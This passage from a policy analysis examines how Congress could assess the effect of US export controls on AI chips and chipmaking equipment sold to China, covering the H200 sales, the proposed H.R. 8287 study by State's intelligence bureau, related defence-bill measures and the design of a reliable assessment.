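The US government changed its chip controls alongside trade talks, which makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with Xi Jinping, and BIS reportedly held back other export control measures during tariff negotiations. Beijing may have rejected the H20 partly to get a better chip. The Congressional Research Service suggested in September 2025 that China might use its security complaints to press for more advanced chips, and three months later Trump offered the H200. But China restricted that chip too, so bargaining does not fully explain the refusal unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips.

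Deliveries also needed the consent of both governments:

**deliveries = the smallest of US approvals, Chinese approvals and Nvidia's supply**

The United States approved sales of about 900,000 chips, but China's limit was below 200,000 and at least 600,000 chips were in storage, so the Chinese limit determined how many chips China imported. An assessor who compared China's imports before and after the reversal would conclude that the American control had been holding back fewer than 200,000 chips. That would be correct only as long as Beijing kept its limit. Without it, the same American control would hold back far more.

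The worldwide shortage affected some chips more than others. Nvidia could not make enough RTX PRO 5500s, and Kwon reports that the company will probably use much of its capacity at TSMC for its new Rubin chips. But if hundreds of thousands of H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, the shortage does not explain why so few were in Chinese data centres.

Chinese companies could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which made the H200 less important to them. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, though Kress expected other customers to make up for any lost sales. At their pace from August to October, licensed Hopper sales to China would have totalled less than $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is even roughly right about the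 size of the overseas business, the reopening of direct sales affected only the smaller of the two legal routes to Nvidia's chips. The new rule may raise Chinese demand for H200s just after Nvidia stopped shipping them.

The trial also lasted only about three months, from the first deliveries to the halt, and models trained on those chips may not appear until 2027. Few Chinese companies would abandon Huawei for a supplier that either government could cut off within weeks. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if both governments promised ten years of open trade.

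INR could learn more by comparing Chinese companies that received about 10,000 H200s with those that received none. If the companies with H200s then ordered fewer Huawei chips than similar companies without them, American chips were replacing Chinese ones. If both groups still bought everything Huawei could deliver, the H200s added to China's computing power. Beijing probably favoured the companies it considered most important, and to account for that, INR would need to know what each company was ordering before August 2026.

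## How Congress can obtain a reliable assessment

The records that would settle many of these disputes already exist, but different organisations hold them. BIS has the licence files, Nvidia knows what it shipped, cloud companies know who rented the chips, and intelligence agencies may know what the buyers did with them. H.R. 8287 would assign the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) to compile this evidence. Congress can also obtain parts of it with its existing powers.

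### The procedure in H.R. 8287

Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House in April 2026, the head of INR would have 360 days from enactment to deliver the report, "in coordination with" the head of BIS and the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. INR would have to consult other agencies, researchers at universities and think tanks, and American chip, equipment and computing companies. The State Department would post the report on its website, and INR could add a classified annex.

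The bill gives INR no power to make companies answer questions and no extra money or staff. It also sets no deadline for BIS to hand over its files, which could cause trouble because other agencies have struggled to get BIS's background reports on buyers even when reviewing licences for those buyers. The bill doesn't specify what happens if INR and BIS disagree. INR could publish its view anyway, weaken it, or miss its own deadline while the two argue.

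The bill also doesn't define a "control". The October 2022 rule could count as one control or as a dozen, and each Chinese company on the Entity List could count as another, so INR might assess ten controls or several hundred. All the companies INR must consult are American, but ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers hold much of the evidence about equipment and memory. INR could ask them for it, but they could refuse.

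The report would go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations and Banking committees. The recipients do not include the intelligence and armed services committees, which more often deal with secret evidence about Chinese weapons.

### Where the bill stands

Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the bill with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, on April 15, 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. That is the last action on record, so the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill separately. The committee vote was probably unanimous, despite the disputed subject, because a study commits members to little.

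Stanton's House amendment in June to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, kept the April procedure unchanged. This suggests that the committee had not altered it much.

The House almost certainly never debated that amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that House leaders allowed votes on 320 amendments before the House passed its version of the defence bill, 216–212, on July 22. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists them, and none is Stanton's. The list skips one number, but most of it is alphabetical by sponsor, and the gap is not where his name would appear.

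Negotiators could still have added the study later. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and has separate divisions for the State Department and the intelligence agencies, either of which would be a natural place for the study. The Business Times names three export control bills in the package, but not H.R. 8287. This is only weak evidence that negotiators left it out, since news reports often ignore requirements for studies. If they left it out, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a member will have to reintroduce it.

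### What each contributor knows and wants

BIS knows what exporters applied to sell, which conditions it set and why it chose each limit. But INR would be judging BIS's own rules, so BIS could be biased in either direction. Officials who tightened the rules would like to show that the rules worked, while those who approved H200 sales would like to show that the sales did no harm.

BIS's data is also incomplete. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) reports that Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the agency needed more information about controlled goods leaving third countries. If a server goes from California to Malaysia and then to China, American export records cover only the first leg. Borman also said that the controls had slowed China's production of the most advanced chips. He is well informed but not neutral, so INR should test that claim against teardowns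 of Chinese chips.

BIS may have lost some of its knowledge when staff left. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes significant turnover, slower licensing and less contact with the public since early 2025. INR should therefore ask for the memos officials wrote when they drafted each rule, and interview the people who have left. BIS did not prioritize evaluation even when its budget grew. According to GAO, it spent its 2022 and 2023 increases mainly on enforcing controls against Russia and on its new communications office.

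Congress can use licence files to check BIS's account of its own work. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published files on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also alleges that Nvidia wanted to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. Investigators would have to trace the shipments to test this allegation.

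The 26% doesn't show how strict BIS was, because some applications may still have been pending and companies may seek permission to sell more than they expect to deliver. INR would learn more by matching each approval to the chips the company then shipped.

Chip companies know their customers, prices, cancelled orders and repair visits, but companies affected by the controls want different policies. Nvidia would gain from looser rules on chips, American toolmakers would gain if Washington made their Dutch and Japanese rivals follow the same rules, and AI developers with Chinese competitors would gain from tighter controls. These differences help Congress, which can often compare one company's claim with another's accounts. If Lam Research says it lost an order to Tokyo Electron, the order should appear in Tokyo Electron's sales.

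Companies may also say different things in public and in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it was technically feasible to track chips, as his Chip Security Act would require, while the industry opposed the bill. These positions are compatible, because a company can object to the cost of a feasible rule or fear that customers will distrust tracked chips. But a committee that heard only the public objections might have concluded that the technology didn't work.

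To check a claim about lost sales, INR could ask for the forecast that managers used before the rule and the names of the customers who cancelled. It should ask soon, because exporters generally have to keep records for only five years and can start discarding those of the first sales made under the October 2022 rule in October 2027. If the President signed H.R. 8287 on December 31, 2026, INR's report wouldn't be due until December 26, 2027. BIS could ask companies now to preserve the older records.

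Publishing company data is harder than collecting it. Statistical agencies usually protect companies by releasing only totals, but Nvidia makes so many of the AI chips sold to China that a national total would come close to revealing its sales. INR might have to give ranges in the public report and exact figures in the annex.

Intelligence agencies may have informants inside Chinese companies, intercepted messages or records of secret purchases. The agencies have no sales to lose and did not write the rules, but they work for a President who has personally announced chip sales to China. Outsiders cannot check a secret source, but they can sometimes check an agency's finding against later events. For example, if an agency reports that SMIC has doubled the share of its chips that work, Huawei's output should rise within a year, and laboratories can open the new processors to see who made the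 dies.

INR mostly analyses information that other agencies collect. It has a record of independence, including its dissent in an October 2002 intelligence estimate from the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. But INR is part of the State Department, which reviews export licences and negotiates with allies over the controls, so it isn't a complete outsider either.

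A shortage of qualified staff may be a bigger problem than bias. The assessment would need people who understand chip yields, military procurement and statistics. The State Department laid off more than 1,300 people in July 2025, and ODNI announced the next month that it would cut its staff by more than 40%. Before Congress sets a deadline, it should ask INR how many analysts could work on the report full time. The Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers, could lend engineers.

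Researchers outside government have produced much of the best public evidence, including most estimates of Huawei's output, but their work can mix factual claims with policy arguments. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. INR could test the claim about delay with counts of chips and machines. An INR study of China could not settle the claim about leadership, which depends as much on US investment at home as on China's progress. INR should also ask researchers who funds them and trace each number to its origin, because estimates that look independent can share a source.

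### Other ways for Congress to get the evidence

Congress doesn't have to wait for H.R. 8287. The table compares its other options as they stood in early December 2026.

| Route | What Congress gets | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual BIS report | A review of the controls' effects on security and US technology | BIS judges its own rules | BIS has reported for fiscal 2025, without measuring the effects |
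| Licence report under Public Law 119-34 | Applications to supply listed Chinese organisations, and results of end-use checks | Leaves out unlisted buyers | First report was due in August 2026 |
| Requests for BIS records | Licence files and other information BIS has obtained | Committees have to know what to ask for | Warren used the power in July 2026 and Mast in November |
| GAO audit | A review by auditors who work for Congress | GAO's 2024 report did not judge effectiveness | GAO's four later recommendations on staffing and licensing are still open |
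| Hearings and subpoenas | Sworn testimony and internal documents | Foreign companies are hard to compel | Jensen Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026 |
| Independent panel | Technical experts with time to work | Needs money, security clearances and access to files | Congress would have to commission one |

Congress has been asking since 2018 whether export controls work. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to report by December 31 each year on how its controls address threats to national security and affect American scientific and technological leadership. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) met this requirement for fiscal year 2025 without measuring either effect. It could easily do so because the law requires only a "review", not numbers, a method or a separate finding for each control.

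The next report is due on December 31, 2026, and covers the year to September. It should therefore include the approvals and first deliveries of the H200, but not the November rule on overseas data centres. Without a new law, the committees could write to BIS now and ask it to state how many H200s it approved, how many Nvidia shipped and how many BIS expected China to import.

Public Law 119-34, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), requires a more detailed report every year. For each application, BIS must name the exporter, the buyer and the item, estimate the value and give the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of its end-use checks. Only the totals can be public.

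The law covers a buyer only if it is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and is on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a similar BIS list of organisations with military ties. BIS does not allow H200 sales to companies on the Entity List, so the report will probably leave out nearly all the H200 licences. It will also leave out sales to a listed company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for instance. A committee that relied on this report alone could conclude that BIS had licensed hardly any AI chip sales to China in 2026.

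BIS had to deliver the first report by August 19, 2026, a date Export Compliance Daily also gives. Most of the contents are confidential, so the lack of a public copy would not mean that BIS was late. The two committees that receive the report could easily say whether it arrived. According to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, the law gives Congress no information it could not already request. The law's advantage is that it requires BIS to supply the same information every year, which would let an assessor follow changes over time.

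The minority party can demand BIS's files without winning a vote, which it would normally need for a subpoena. In her July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren cited a provision that entitles the chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant committee to "[a]ny information obtained at any time" under the export rules.

Warren asked about a possible gap in the rules for foundries. Since January 2025, foundries such as TSMC have had to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they carry out certain checks on the customer. She argued that this rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing, and that a front company in a third country might therefore again order chips for Huawei. Whether the gap existed is open to legal argument, but TSMC's order records and BIS's files could show whether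 anyone used it.

Hearings work best for getting an admission or starting an investigation. One hearing in December got Huang to reverse his denials about smuggling. Hearings are much worse for getting statistics, because each senator has only a few minutes and a witness can say he doesn't know. Written requests can get better data. The House Select Committee on the CCP got sales data from five equipment makers, two of them foreign, and produced the clearest public account of what China bought.

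An independent panel would suit the technical questions. The National Academies convened one for *Finding Common Ground*, their 1991 study of export controls at the end of the Cold War. A panel could include chip engineers, economists and former officials who disagree about the policy, and it could examine a disputed estimate at length. However, such a study often takes well over a year, and BIS rewrites its rules faster than that.

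INR is still a reasonable choice to lead, mainly because no alternative combines access to secret intelligence with some distance from BIS. Its assessment would be better if the committees used their own power to get BIS's records and gave them to INR, and if GAO checked INR's methods.

### What the bills in the defence package would add

The final NDAA text includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Business Times. On December 9, 2026, the newspaper expected Congress to pass the package within days. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three bills' inclusion just before the Huang hearing. They were not yet law, and the year before, Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

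The AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell-level sales to China for at least 18 months, but BIS already forbids them, so the Act would mainly stop the administration from allowing them later. Comparing China's imports before and after the Act would therefore show no change even if the ban were very effective. The version Mast introduced in the House in December 2025 would also have made BIS notify Congress before licensing powerful AI chips for China, much as the government does for large arms sales. If the final law includes this, Congress will learn of approvals before the chips ship rather than months later. A ban that began at the end of 2026 would last until at least mid-2028, so INR's report could arrive in time to inform a decision on renewing it.

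The Chip Security Act could produce better evidence about smuggling than any court case. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips for verifying whether someone has diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software that confirms a chip's location or "periodic on-site audits".

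Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice because owners can prepare for periodic audits. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that even a surprise visit might fail if the inspector only counted machines. A location check that requires a response from the chip itself would be harder to fake.

Random checks would also allow INR to estimate the total with a known margin of error:

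**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here n is the number of chips checked, p is the share found in China, and the margin gives a 95% range. Suppose American companies have exported a million chips with working location checks, and BIS picks 1,000 of them at random. If 20 are in China, p is 2% and the margin is about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate is then 20,000 smuggled chips, with a range of roughly 11,000 to 29,000. This range is far narrower than the CNAS range for 2024.

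Chips that do not respond would add more uncertainty than the small sample. If another 50 of the 1,000 did not respond, they might be switched off, behind a strict firewall or in China. The true number could then be anywhere from about 20,000 to 70,000, even before the margin of error. BIS would have to send inspectors to find the chips that did not respond. It would also learn little about chips exported before the mechanism existed, which include all those smuggled so far.

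If H.R. 8287 and the other measure became law on the same day, INR's first report would be due five days before Commerce's deadline for requiring the mechanism, so it would contain hardly any location data unless Commerce acted early.

The MATCH Act would make equipment controls easier to check because its ban covers the whole country. Any restricted machine that reached China would need an explanation, whichever factory received it. The Act's limits on servicing would also test whether Chinese factories depend on foreign engineers and spare parts. If they do, their output should begin to fall some time after servicing stops, even though they keep all their machines.

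Chinese companies will probably rush to buy machines before any ban takes effect, so INR should use purchases from before the bill looked likely to pass as its baseline. INR will also struggle to separate the effects of the three acts from one another and from those of BIS's rule on overseas data centres, since their effects could all begin in 2027. Congress could stagger the starting dates to make the effects easier to tell apart, but the benefit of a clearer study would not justify giving Chinese buyers more time to stockpile.

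### Designing the assessment

Congress could improve the assessment most by requiring BIS to record a baseline before each new rule takes effect. BIS would state how many chips or machines China gets now, how many it expects China to get over the next two years with and without the rule, and what result would count as failure. It could give the figures to the committees in confidence if publishing them would help smugglers. This would prevent officials from choosing an easy target afterwards and give INR a forecast to test.

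There is still time to collect a baseline for the rule on overseas data centres. Existing estimates of rented computing power vary so widely that outsiders might not notice if rentals fell from 2 million to 1 million H100-equivalents. But data centres that already serve large Chinese customers need a licence by mid-February 2027. If BIS asks every applicant how much computing time it sold to each Chinese company in 2026, it will have a baseline that nobody can reconstruct later.

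INR should judge linked controls as a group, but the bill calls for a verdict on each one. INR can divide the credit fairly by working out what each control adds in every order in which the government might lift them, then averaging the results. The table uses the invented example from earlier, in which China makes 400,000 chips a year with both an equipment control and a memory control in place and would make 1.5 million with neither.

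| Control lifted first | Chips credited to the equipment control | Chips credited to the memory control |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0 | 1,100,000 |
| Memory | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Average | 250,000 | 850,000 |

The two averages add up to the 1.1 million chips that the controls together hold back. They divide the credit between the controls, but they shouldn't be used to decide what to repeal. If the government planned to lift only one control, the relevant figure would be the effect of lifting it while the other stayed in force.

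INR should give a range and a probability for every finding. US intelligence agencies already share a scale in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. INR could write, for example, that the memory control very likely reduced Huawei's output in 2026, probably by 20% to 60%. It should rate the quality of the evidence separately, because analysts can reach the same probability from a dozen sources or from one. For each public finding, it should also say whether classified evidence supports it and whether the conclusion in the annex is different. Otherwise the public version could sound more certain than the classified one.

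Ranges allow Congress to check INR's judgement later. If INR gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 of the true values should fall inside them once better data arrives. If only eight do, INR was far too confident and readers should widen its next set of ranges.

That check requires more than one report, but H.R. 8287 provides for only one. A single assessment would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink sharply by 2028, so a memory control that looked very effective in 2027 might look much weaker a year later. Congress could ask for a full assessment every two years and a short update of the main figures in between. BIS could supply the figures with the annual report it already has to write.

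Finally, Congress should pay for outside review before INR publishes. A small panel with security clearances could see the annex and the company data. Before seeing INR's estimates, it could make its own for a few central numbers, such as Huawei's output and the number of smuggled chips. GAO could check whether INR had followed the method it announced in advance. BIS should have a right to reply in the report but no power to delay it. If the panel's estimate of smuggled chips were three times INR's, INR should print both figures in the public version and explain which assumption caused the difference.
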